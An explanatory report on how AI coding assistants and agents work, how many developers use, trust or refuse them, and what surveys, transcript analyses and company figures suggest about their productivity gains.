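# Why some developers refuse AI coding assistants, and what the evidence says about productivity

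## What AI coding assistants do, and how many developers use, trust or refuse them

An AI coding assistant uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write or change code for a software developer. These tools first reached a wide public in 2021, when GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's code, released a preview of GitHub Copilot. Five years later, most professional programmers use one. A minority refuse to, some because they doubt that the tools save any time and others for reasons unrelated to time.

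### How programmers work, and how a language model produces code

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. A typical piece of work begins with a request, such as fixing a button that does nothing on certain phones or adding invoices in a second currency. The programmer reads the existing code to find where the change belongs, writes the new code, and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right results for known inputs. The programmer then submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues check before the change joins the main program. This check is called code review. A reviewer may ask for a clearer name in the code, point out a case the programmer forgot, or reject the approach.

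Once the team accepts the change, it goes into production, the computers that serve real users. Somebody then has to maintain it, which means understanding it well enough to repair it when it fails and adapt it when the law or the software around it changes. Often that person did not write the code and starts working on it years later.

A language model can help at almost every one of these points, because nearly all of them involve text. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its makers train it on enormous amounts of text, including a great deal of public code, adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a short chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, the finished model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likely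 tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until there is a complete function or answer. If the text so far is a note that the next function will count the days between two dates, the most likely continuation is code that does so, since the training text held thousands of similar functions. The makers of recent models then train them further on programming tasks, rewarding output that passes tests.

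This procedure does not check whether the output is true. The most likely continuation can be a call to a function that has a plausible name but does not exist. Invented output that a model presents as correct is usually called a hallucination. The model also works only from its training and the text it receives, so it cannot take into account a company rule that everyone knows but nobody wrote down.

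### From autocomplete to coding agents

Copilot began as autocomplete. As the developer types, the editor sends the code around the cursor to a model and shows the suggested next lines in grey. The developer can accept them with one key or keep typing. This works best for boilerplate, which is routine code that has a well-known form and takes little thought to write. Each suggestion is short enough to read in a few seconds.

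Chat followed with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer describes a problem or pastes in an error message, and the model replies with an explanation or a block of code to copy into the program. These blocks are larger than autocomplete suggestions, and developers also use chat to ask about code they do not understand. In its basic form, the model receives only what the developer types or pastes into the chat.

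A coding agent carries out a whole task itself. Software around the model gives it a set of commands, such as opening a file, replacing certain lines or running the tests. After each command, the software adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next command. If a test fails, the agent uses the failure message to try again, without human involvement. Running the code exposes many hallucinations, since a call to a function that does not exist fails at once, but it does not expose errors that no test covers. The developer may receive a finished pull request that touches dozens of files.

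The line between a chat tool and an agent is not always clear. *Survey Questions*, from DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build software, lists four modes of AI use: predictive text, chat, a "collaborative" mode for broad, coordinated code changes, and an agent mode in which AI works in the background, possibly without direct oversight. Two developers who both report using an agent may therefore work differently, with one approving each step and the other reading only the result.

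Agents went from a minority tool to the standard one within about a year. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), by the software company JetBrains, found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026. Between January and that survey, use of Anthropic's agent Claude Code rose from 18% to 39% of developers worldwide, and use of OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Copilot fell to 21%, from 29% a year earlier. So opinions about "AI tools" from the middle of 2025 are mostly about autocomplete and chat.

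### Refusal, selective use and full delegation

Refusal is a deliberate decision not to use AI coding assistants, so it excludes developers whose employers block the tools and those who simply haven't tried one. These groups are easy to confuse in survey data. In 2025, 28% of those who answered Stack Overflow's questions about agents agreed that their company's rules did not allow them to use such tools. Other developers use an assistant reluctantly, mainly because their employer expects it.

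At the other extreme, a developer hands over whole tasks and accepts the results with little or no reading. Programmers call the purest form of this "vibe coding". Stack Overflow's 2025 survey defined the term loosely, as generating software from prompts to a language model, yet 77% of respondents said it was not part of their professional work. About 15% said it was.

Most people are somewhere between the two and use assistants selectively, for some kinds of work but not others. In the 2025 survey, 25,349 respondents listed tasks that they did not plan to give to AI. Of these respondents, 76% listed deployment and monitoring (putting software into production and watching it), 69% project planning, and 59% committing and reviewing code. Only 29% listed writing code, and 20% searching for answers.

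A year later, developers still limited their use of AI in much the same way, though the tools had changed. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, and 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Agents had not led to full delegation by spring 2026 either. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a short survey of 1,100 people in late April. Use of agents had risen to 59%, but 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely unattended, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

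Refusers and selective users thus share many concerns. A developer who uses an agent for tests but keeps it away from the payment system has the same worry about using AI there as a colleague who uses no AI.

### The survey record up to 2025

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023, making it the longest series on the subject. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In 2025, 47.1% used them every day.

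The same year's tables have the best available count of people who had decided against the tools. Of 33,662 respondents, 16.2% did not use AI in their development process and did not plan to. Another 5.3% did not use it yet but meant to start soon. Among professional developers the share with no plans was 14.7%, and it rose with experience:

| Respondents in 2025 | Do not use AI and do not plan to |
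|---|---|
| Professionals with 1–5 years of work experience | 12.3% |
| Professionals with 5–10 years | 13.1% |
| Professionals with more than 10 years | 16.5% |
| People still learning to code | 19.5% |

Learners, in the last row, abstained more often than any group of professionals, which is surprising if one pictures refusers as veterans set in their ways.

While use was rising, opinion seemed to worsen. Favourable views of AI tools fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, and unfavourable ones rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. Stack Overflow attributes this to novelty wearing off as people ran into inaccurate or confusing output. That may be part of it, but another explanation is that different people answered the survey each year.

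In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 76% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 24% did neither. It would be odd for only 6.4% to hold an unfavourable view if that 24% had been asked, so the 2024 question about attitude probably went only to people who used AI or planned to. In 2025 it clearly went to everyone, since 33,412 people answered it, almost as many as answered the question about use. If none of the 16.2% who had no plans to use AI in 2025 felt favourable towards it, then the 59.7% who felt favourable all came from the other 83.8%. That puts the favourable share of people who used AI or planned to at 71%, practically the same as the year before.

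That is the extreme case, and the true fall among users is between one and twelve points. Still, the popular view that developers used the tools more but liked them less in 2025 depends heavily on a fall that may be small.

In mid-2025, when four in five developers were using AI tools, 45.7% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 32.7% trusted it, including 3.1% who trusted it highly. Most of the rest were neutral. Distrust was 31% a year earlier, according to Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). If the 2024 question on trust also left out people with no plans to use AI, some of the increase comes from including them in 2025.

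Distrust was strongest among the most experienced developers, 20.7% of whom highly distrusted the output. Trust also varied widely by country, with 56% of respondents in India trusting the tools at least somewhat, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. The most common complaint was output that is "almost right, but not quite", which 66% had encountered, followed by the time it takes to debug AI-generated code, at 45%. One in five had become less confident in their own problem-solving.

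### The 2026 surveys

Stack Overflow published its next annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), in October, with 30,903 responses. Of those who gave an opinion on AI tools, 62.0% viewed them favourably, 21.5% viewed them unfavourably and 15.3% were neutral. Among daily users, 71% viewed them favourably.

For trust, Stack Overflow dropped the scale from high trust to high distrust and offered a list of conditions. The 14,304 answers divide as follows:

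| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow adds up every 2026 answer that contains some trust, arrives at 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. But a developer who thinks that AI code is often wrong and always needs checking would have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025, and could tick "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind. The 31% also does not match the 2025 table,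 where the trusting answers add up to 32.7%. Trust may well have grown anyway, since the tools had improved.

In the table, almost half of the respondents say their trust depends on how easy the output is to check, which varies widely by task. A function with good tests takes seconds to verify, while a change across thirty files in an unfamiliar program may take a reviewer most of a day.

Most respondents who do not use AI tools are also missing from the trust table, unless they chose "do not trust it for most work tasks". Only 74 people, or 0.5%, chose the answer for those who are unsure or do not use AI tools. But 83% of respondents to the same survey used at least one AI tool, according to *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) by the training company Ardan Labs, so about 17% used none. The non-users may have skipped the question, or Stack Overflow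 may not have asked them. Fewer than half of all respondents answered it.

This affects any count of sceptics. If the 12.3% already includes non-users, it is roughly the share of all respondents who do not trust AI with most of their work. If it leaves out all non-users, and all of them would have given that answer, the share is about 27%. The question about attitude drew nearly the same number of answers, 14,428, so its 62% probably leaves out many non-users too. Comparing it with the 60% of 2025 therefore does not show that opinion has recovered.

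#### Who answers such surveys

A larger reason to doubt every figure so far is that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people in a study differ from those left out.

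It is hard to guess whether the survey overstates or understates AI use. Enthusiasts may be more willing to answer questions about AI. But developers who now put their questions to an assistant have less reason to visit Stack Overflow, and 64% of the 2026 respondents visited the site less for simple questions than they used to. Responses fell from more than 49,000 in 2025 to under 31,000 in 2026. If the people who left are the heaviest users of AI, the survey understates use, and by a little more each year.

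Our World in Data, a research group that publishes long-run statistics, has also reworked Stack Overflow's usage series. It recalculates the share who use AI from the individual answers, counting only professional developers who answered the question. This excludes students and hobbyists, but the series still has a break in 2026. Through 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process", and a professional was anyone who described themselves as a developer by profession. In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work and had people tick each kind they used. It also dropped the old description of a professional, so Our World in Data instead counts people who create code as a primary part of their job.

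Each of these changes can move the figure even if no developer changes their habits. The two nearest values, 80.8% of professionals in 2025 and 83% of all respondents in 2026, are close enough that the wording could explain the difference. A plateau would not be surprising, since so few non-users remain. But a list of tools to tick tends to remind respondents of tools they have used, and a broader question about work includes people who use a chatbot for email but never for code.

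SlashData (2026), a market research firm, estimates that 28% of professional developers did not engage with AI in any way in early 2024, falling to 24% in early 2025 and 12% in early 2026. JetBrains, which does more than most to balance its sample, surveyed more than 15,000 professionals, set quotas by region, and reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. This weighting cannot correct for people who ignore surveys about AI because the subject annoys them. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools.

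| Survey | Date | Who counts as a non-user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual | 2025 | No AI tools in the development process | 21.5% |
| Stack Overflow, short survey | April 2026 | Neither agents nor other AI tools, and no plan to use agents | 21% |
| Ardan Labs, reporting Stack Overflow's annual survey | 2026 | No AI tool of any kind at work | 17% |
| SlashData | Early 2026 | No engagement with AI models, tools or services | 12% |
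| JetBrains | May–July 2026 | No use of coding agents at work in a typical week | 10% |

JetBrains has the narrowest definition of use and still the fewest non-users, so differences between the samples must account for much of the spread. The rise in non-use in Stack Overflow's chart seems to come from a labelling mistake. The chart compares the April figure with 14% for the year before, which would mean that non-use had grown by half. But in the 2025 table, 13.8% is the share who used AI only in copilot or autocomplete mode, and a separate 37.9% had no plans to use agents. The chart seems to have swapped the two labels.

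Probably between one in ten and one in five developers used no AI at work in 2026. The share who refuse in the strict sense must be smaller, but no survey has measured it. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey came closest with the answer "No, and I don't plan to", which the company replaced in 2026 with "I don't use AI tools".

#### Adoption and daily use

Figures for daily AI use depend partly on who is counted. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that daily use rose from 47% in 2025 to 58% in a February 2026 survey of almost 900 people. In the October results, 73% used AI daily, but that is a share of people who already use coding assistants or agents. Stack Overflow also says that 80% of its respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, though this figure appears to cover only daily users.

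LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed nearly 600 people about the tools in their organisations. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, reports that Claude Code led with 78% adoption, followed by Anthropic's Claude chat at 64% and Copilot at 56%. The article contrasts these figures with "daily use" of 50%, 18% and 14%, but the lower figures come from a question about which one tool sees the most active use. An organisation with three tools can name only one, so these figures have to be lower even if every engineer uses all three every day. Copilot's drop from 56% to 14% means that it is seldom the most actively used tool where it is installed, but is little evidence of how many people use it each day.

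Kapani does have a point about purchasing. Dan Moore of the software company FusionAuth, quoted in the article, suspects that engineers bypass company-approved tools to use better ones. A developer who ignores the official assistant may therefore be paying for a different one rather than refusing AI.

### Why non-users abstain

The big surveys count non-users but hardly ever ask them why they don't use the tools. The most direct evidence comes from a related group, scientists who write code for their research. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 of them between 10 July and 25 August 2025. About a quarter did not regularly use generative AI for programming, having either never tried it or given it up, and 210 of them answered an open question about their reasons. Two of the researchers separately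 sorted the answers into themes, then settled their disagreements by discussion. One answer could fall under several themes.

| Reason | Answers (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance: AI would hinder one's own skills | 45 | 21.4% |
| Ethical concerns | 45 | 21.4% |
| No need for such a tool | 42 | 20.0% |
| Inefficiency: no time saved, or time lost | 41 | 19.5% |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output | 40 | 19.0% |
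| Existing tools are enough | 21 | 10.0% |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 | 9.0% |
| Privacy | 10 | 4.8% |
| Enjoyment of writing code | 9 | 4.3% |

The top five are so close that their order means nothing. No single objection dominates.

Respondents who cited self-reliance wrote that they wanted to understand their own code and would not learn it well if a machine supplied the answer. Some preferred to work without the tools even though they knew it would take longer. The ethical concerns were mostly about AI's environmental impact and the conduct of the companies behind it, including their use of copyrighted work for training. Several respondents who complained of inefficiency had seriously tried the tools. One had spent hours on a bug caused by a call to a function that did not exist, which is a common kind of AI hallucination.

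Only part of this is refusal. "I don't write enough for it to be worth my time" describes a lack of need, and the 19 people who were unfamiliar with the tools had not decided whether to use them. One answer mentioned cost or lack of access. Seven came from people who did use AI in narrow cases, so they were selective users counted in the wrong group.

Scientists are also not typical professional developers. Graduate students were the largest group in the sample (331 of 868), nearly all respondents worked at American universities, and only 21 called themselves research software engineers. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and call the result a convenience sample. The 20% who saw no need for an assistant would presumably be a smaller share among professionals, because it is far easier to do without one when writing a forty-line script to analyse one experiment than when maintaining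 a bank's software. Enjoyment might matter more to people who chose programming as a career, but that is a guess, because nobody has asked them the same open question on this scale.

The survey's date also matters more for some of the reasons than for others. Among the scientists who did use AI, 64% relied mainly on ChatGPT, and only 9 of 609 named Claude Code as their main tool, so those who had given up on AI had probably been using a chat window. Their complaints about accuracy and wasted time are about particular tools in 2025, and newer tools can make those complaints out of date. Better tools would not remove the ethical objections, because even an assistant that writes flawless code is trained on other people's work and uses electricity. An experiment can test part of the case for self-reliance, by measuring whether people who lean on an assistant learn less, but some respondents simply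 wanted to understand what they had written, whatever an experiment found.

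## What experienced users hand over, and the gains they report

Developers who use AI coding assistants tend to hand over routine code, tests, throwaway scripts, code in languages they barely know, and long mechanical changes to old programs. Many report that this at least doubles what they get done. These figures are hard to interpret because finishing a task ten times faster adds little if the task hardly mattered.

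### Work that is slow to type and quick to check

What developers hand over depends partly on what they enjoy. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) describes a survey in which Sergeyuk and colleagues asked 481 programmers about five activities. The programmers most wanted to hand over tests and written text such as documentation, which they enjoyed least. They most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to give that up.

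Personal taste doesn't explain why handing work over would save time, though. That depends on whether the work is quicker to check than to write, as the tasks developers usually hand over are.

| Work | Why it is slow by hand | How the developer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate, such as code that saves a web form to a database | Many lines that follow a known pattern | Reading it, since a departure from the pattern stands out |
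| Tests | A few separate lines for every case | Comparing each expected result with what the program should do |
| One-off scripts, such as one that renames 4,000 files | Looking up commands for a job that comes up once | Running it on a copy and looking at the result |
| Code in an unfamiliar language | Looking up how the language expresses a familiar idea | Running it |
| Migrations, such as replacing an outdated function in 300 places | The same small edit, hundreds of times | Running the tests that passed before the change |

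Work in unfamiliar languages fits this pattern least well. An experienced programmer can see that a small program runs and gives the right answer, but may miss a fault that only someone fluent in the language would notice.

Whether delegating a task saves time depends heavily on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, describing it to an agent and checking the result takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the agent fails, the developer has lost c hours and must still do the task by hand, so the expected time is c + (1 − p)T. Delegation saves time on average when c is less than pT.

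An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a migration that takes three hours by hand. If describing the task and checking the result takes half an hour, and the developer does the migration by hand when the agent fails, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 hours, which saves almost two hours. The agent might be just as reliable on a three-hour change to the code that charges customers' cards, but the developer would have to think through every case again to be sure of the result. If that takes two and a half hours, the expected time is 2.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the job by hand.

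The formula favours agents by assuming that the developer catches every failure, but it also undervalues them, since a failed attempt often leaves something usable. It still explains how two competent developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, if one spends the week on forms and scripts and the other makes subtle changes to an old program in which almost everything is slow to check.

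For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 respondents who used assistants, the second had 101, and 95 people answered both. About 82% said they spent less time writing code. Some of the time saved went into what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work (directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it). The surveys went only to people already using assistants, so they don't cover those who tried one and gave up, and both took place before agents became widespread.

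Mali and colleagues ran their own survey later, between June and September 2026, and got a different result. Their 48 respondents rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once without. Ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code hardly differed. With AI, respondents reported searching documentation less, using a debugger (a tool for stepping through a program line by line) less, and spending less effort breaking problems into parts. The two studies asked different questions, and a developer can agree that writing code is still part of the work while spending far fewer hours on it. The sample was also small, and partly recruited through programming forums, so the survey is limited evidence.

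### Programmers who changed their minds, and some who argue with refusers

Thomas Ptacek, who has written software professionally since the 1990s, criticized developers who refuse AI tools in a much-discussed essay, *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025). Ptacek's main point is that most code in most projects is tedious, so a tool that writes tedious code well can do much of the job. Some object that developers won't know what is in their programs, and Ptacek replies that they have always been responsible for what they merge and should read it. Ptacek also argues that people who gave up after pasting code from a chat window are judging the wrong tool, since an agent tests its own code.

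That last argument is a strong reply to complaints about invented functions, but it is weaker against developers whose work is mostly not tedious code. They could accept everything Ptacek says about tedious code and still gain little from an assistant.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis and loves writing code line by line, made a similar appeal in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (2026). Sanfilippo describes using Claude Code to find the cause of tests that failed only now and then because of timing, which is miserable work by hand. Claude Code also wrote a small C library that runs a model for comparing texts, which Sanfilippo could check against an existing implementation that should give the same output. Given the design document for a change Sanfilippo had already made to Redis, Claude Code reproduced the change in about twenty minutes. Sanfilippo advises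 doubters to test the tools over weeks, since five minutes is only long enough to confirm what they already believe.

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the infrastructure company HashiCorp, tested agents more systematically. In *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), he describes doing each piece of work by hand and then getting an agent to produce an equally good version without seeing his. The process was slow and unpleasant, but it taught him which jobs agents reliably get right, and that an agent that can check its own work usually fixes its mistakes. He now hands over the jobs an agent is almost certain to get right and works on something else in the meantime.

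Some of these examples make the agent look better than it would in ordinary work, because a person had already done much of the thinking. Hashimoto knew the solution before writing the instructions, and Sanfilippo had a finished design to hand over. Developers usually have to do that thinking first, and it takes time with or without an assistant.

The sharpest reversal is that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had refused even autocomplete and typed everything in vim, a text editor operated entirely from the keyboard. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, Pachocki changed course after seeing what the newest models could do. "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore," Pachocki said of OpenAI, where people now manage groups of Codex agents. OpenAI sells Codex, so this is also advertising. Still, Pachocki had refused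 because of being, in the interview's words, "very pedantic" about code, a reason many refusers share.

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django who has long written about these tools, said in a September post that 2026 was the year when working with agents took off for "pretty much everyone" (Willison, 2026). But most respondents to Stack Overflow's April survey rarely or never let an agent run entirely unattended, which suggests that he is describing keen users rather than developers in general.

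### How far delegation had reached by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, has some of the most detailed figures on delegation within one company. OpenAI estimated how long a person would take to do each task its researchers gave to agents, and how often the agents finished without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
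|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In the formula above, doubling the success rate doubles the break-even time, which is the longest a researcher can spend describing and checking a task without losing time overall. For a three-hour task, it rises from about 41 minutes in March to 83 minutes in October, so many more tasks become worth trying.

Part of the rise may have come from a change in the tasks researchers assigned, a possibility OpenAI raised, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the researchers had learned by October which requests fail and stopped making them, the success rate would rise with no change in the model. That knowledge would help the researchers, but a newcomer using the same agents should expect to fail more often.

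Success rates also varied widely around the average. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching a model's measurements during training for signs of trouble. The rate was 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A plausible reason is that a researcher can confirm a reported problem by looking at a chart, whereas serving code has to be correct and fast on particular hardware. A developer who writes serving code and one who monitors training would therefore have good reason to describe the same agents very differently, even within one company.

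Tasks that an agent doesn't finish alone can still succeed with help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, citing an earlier OpenAI report, notes that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's staff are not typical users. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% on September, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Over 220 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $530,000, more than most companies pay an engineer in a year, though running its own models presumably costs OpenAI much less. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running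 at once at their daily peak. Running time doesn't measure output, and the researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor judgement about research.

The same researchers valued the tools highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for overstating the tools' value.

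Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Outside the laboratories, there are figures on what people ask AI agents to do, but few on whether the agents succeed. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, analysed use of Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request for work that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The first figure counts anyone who made a single such request, even if it failed.

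### Speed gain, value gain and task substitution

Two people can report very different gains from the same week of work with AI if one measures speed and the other measures value. A speed gain compares how long a set of tasks takes with and without AI. A value gain compares how much the finished work is worth. The two gains differ when some kinds of work take so little effort with AI that people do work they would otherwise have skipped, which is called task substitution.

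Suppose a researcher wants an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it would take 10 hours by hand and takes 1 hour with an agent, so the speed gain is 10 times. But the dashboard is a convenience that the researcher would never have spent 10 hours on, and thinks is about as useful as 2 hours of other work. The value gain from the hour with AI is therefore 2 times.

The gap carries over to the whole week. Say the researcher spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week on such dashboards and 35 hours on work that AI doesn't speed up. Measured by time, the week holds 50 + 35 = 85 hours of work, so the researcher seems 2.1 times as fast. Measured by value, it holds 10 + 35 = 45 hours' worth, or just over 1.1 times as much as a normal week. The first figure is nearly twice the second, even though the researcher has reported everything accurately.

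The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed. An assistant may let someone do important work they couldn't do before, such as fixing a bug in a program written in a language they never learned. Speed comparisons don't capture this gain, because the work would not have been done without AI.

Even when every task is worth doing, the size of a speed gain depends on which tasks are timed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent and four hours in meetings. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the researcher gets through sixteen hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings. That is twenty hours of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times. Starting from a day before AI, with the same four hours of each, gives a smaller gain. AI cuts the coding to one hour and the meetings still take four,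 so the same work takes five hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.6 times. A survey that only asks people how much faster they are will collect a mixture of both answers.

### What users say they gain

METR built this distinction into a survey of 349 technical workers, which it ran from February to April 2026 and published in May. The group included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years and used agents for 7 months.

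METR asked respondents how long it would have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI, how many equally skilled copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median answers implied that AI increased value by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The median for speed was higher, at 3 times, as task substitution would predict.

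For March 2025, respondents' median estimate was 1.3 times the value. It was 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents gave all three estimates in one sitting, so the rise from 2025 to 2026 is recalled rather than measured.

METR is sceptical of its own figures. Its trial in early 2025 found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, reported the smallest value gains of any subgroup in the new survey. They may be better calibrated, may give too much weight to one finding, or may do work that AI helps less.

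METR then examined seven respondents who had claimed a value gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two had made some of their work public, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gain. Two others described agent abilities that METR found hard to believe. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

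Selection probably inflates the figures too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, and those who used AI most reported the largest gains. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, because employees don't receive most of the value the tools create and some answers exceeded the respondent's entire estimated pay.

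Surveys by Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, seem to show gains shrinking. In *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, only 26% reported saving ten hours or more, and 28% had noticeably less friction in their work than before AI, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

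This would be a remarkable collapse in a year when the tools improved and use of them grew, and there are reasons to suspect the measurement. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* shows that the series had already jumped once, from 38% of developers saving any time at all in 2024 to 99% in 2025. Working habits seldom change that fast. Atlassian (2025) surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and its question was unusually broad, covering AI's effect on the entire working week, including tasks other than coding. If the 2026 question was narrower, fewer people would report saving ten hours even if they saved as much time as before. A different mix of countries could have a similar effect, because attitudes to AI vary a lot between countries in Stack Overflow's data.

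The difference between "more than 10 hours" and "ten or more" is too slight to matter much.

A real fall is possible too. Someone who has used AI for two years may no longer remember how long things took without it, and may compare this month with last month. Employers may have raised their expectations to match the faster pace. Some of the saved time may also have gone into dealing with the output. Engineering leaders in the 2026 survey spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Harris (2026), in *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes*, interprets the survey as showing that friction elsewhere in the workflow is using up the savings. That may be so, but Atlassian has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells software for organising workflows.

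Comparing the two surveys suggests that neither is strong evidence. Someone who saves ten hours of a forty-hour week does the same work in thirty, or 1.33 times as fast. In 2025, about two thirds of Atlassian's respondents were above that level, roughly in line with METR's median of 1.3 for the same spring. In 2026, only a quarter of Atlassian's respondents reached it, while METR's median respondent reported twice the value and three times the speed. Either the samples differ greatly, or people asked for hours saved are thinking of something different from people asked for a multiplier.

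### Estimates from transcripts and merged code

Amy Deng of METR tried a method that doesn't depend on developers' opinions of their own speed, analysing 5,305 Claude Code session transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026. One language model condensed the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to do the successful parts without AI. The second model was told to count failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents as zero.

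Deng measured the time each person spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person worked with several agents in it. Deng then divided the estimated time without AI by the time spent, which gave a time savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, for several reasons:

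- **Task substitution.** In one sample of eight pull requests, the equivalent of 3.5 would not have existed without AI. They made up about 47% of the estimated time.
- **Choice of tasks.** People use an agent where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day.
- **Specialisation.** METR's staff mostly do work they know well, so they would have needed less time by hand than the general "experienced engineer" the model had to imagine.
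- **Overestimates by the model.** In most of 34 test cases, the model's estimate was higher than a person's. The two typically differed by a factor of two to three.

The time count could err in the same direction because it may miss some of the checking. If a developer spends twenty minutes reading a long change without typing, those minutes aren't counted. When several staff members estimated their own speed gains for a few days, all their figures were below the method's central estimate, most of them well below.

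The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running agents in parallel might explain a good part of the gain, but this person might equally have found more low-value tasks to hand out. Transcripts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adapted Deng's method to finished code. It examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Epoch used the middle estimate and added up the hours for each person on each day.

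| Quarter | Days with merged work | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

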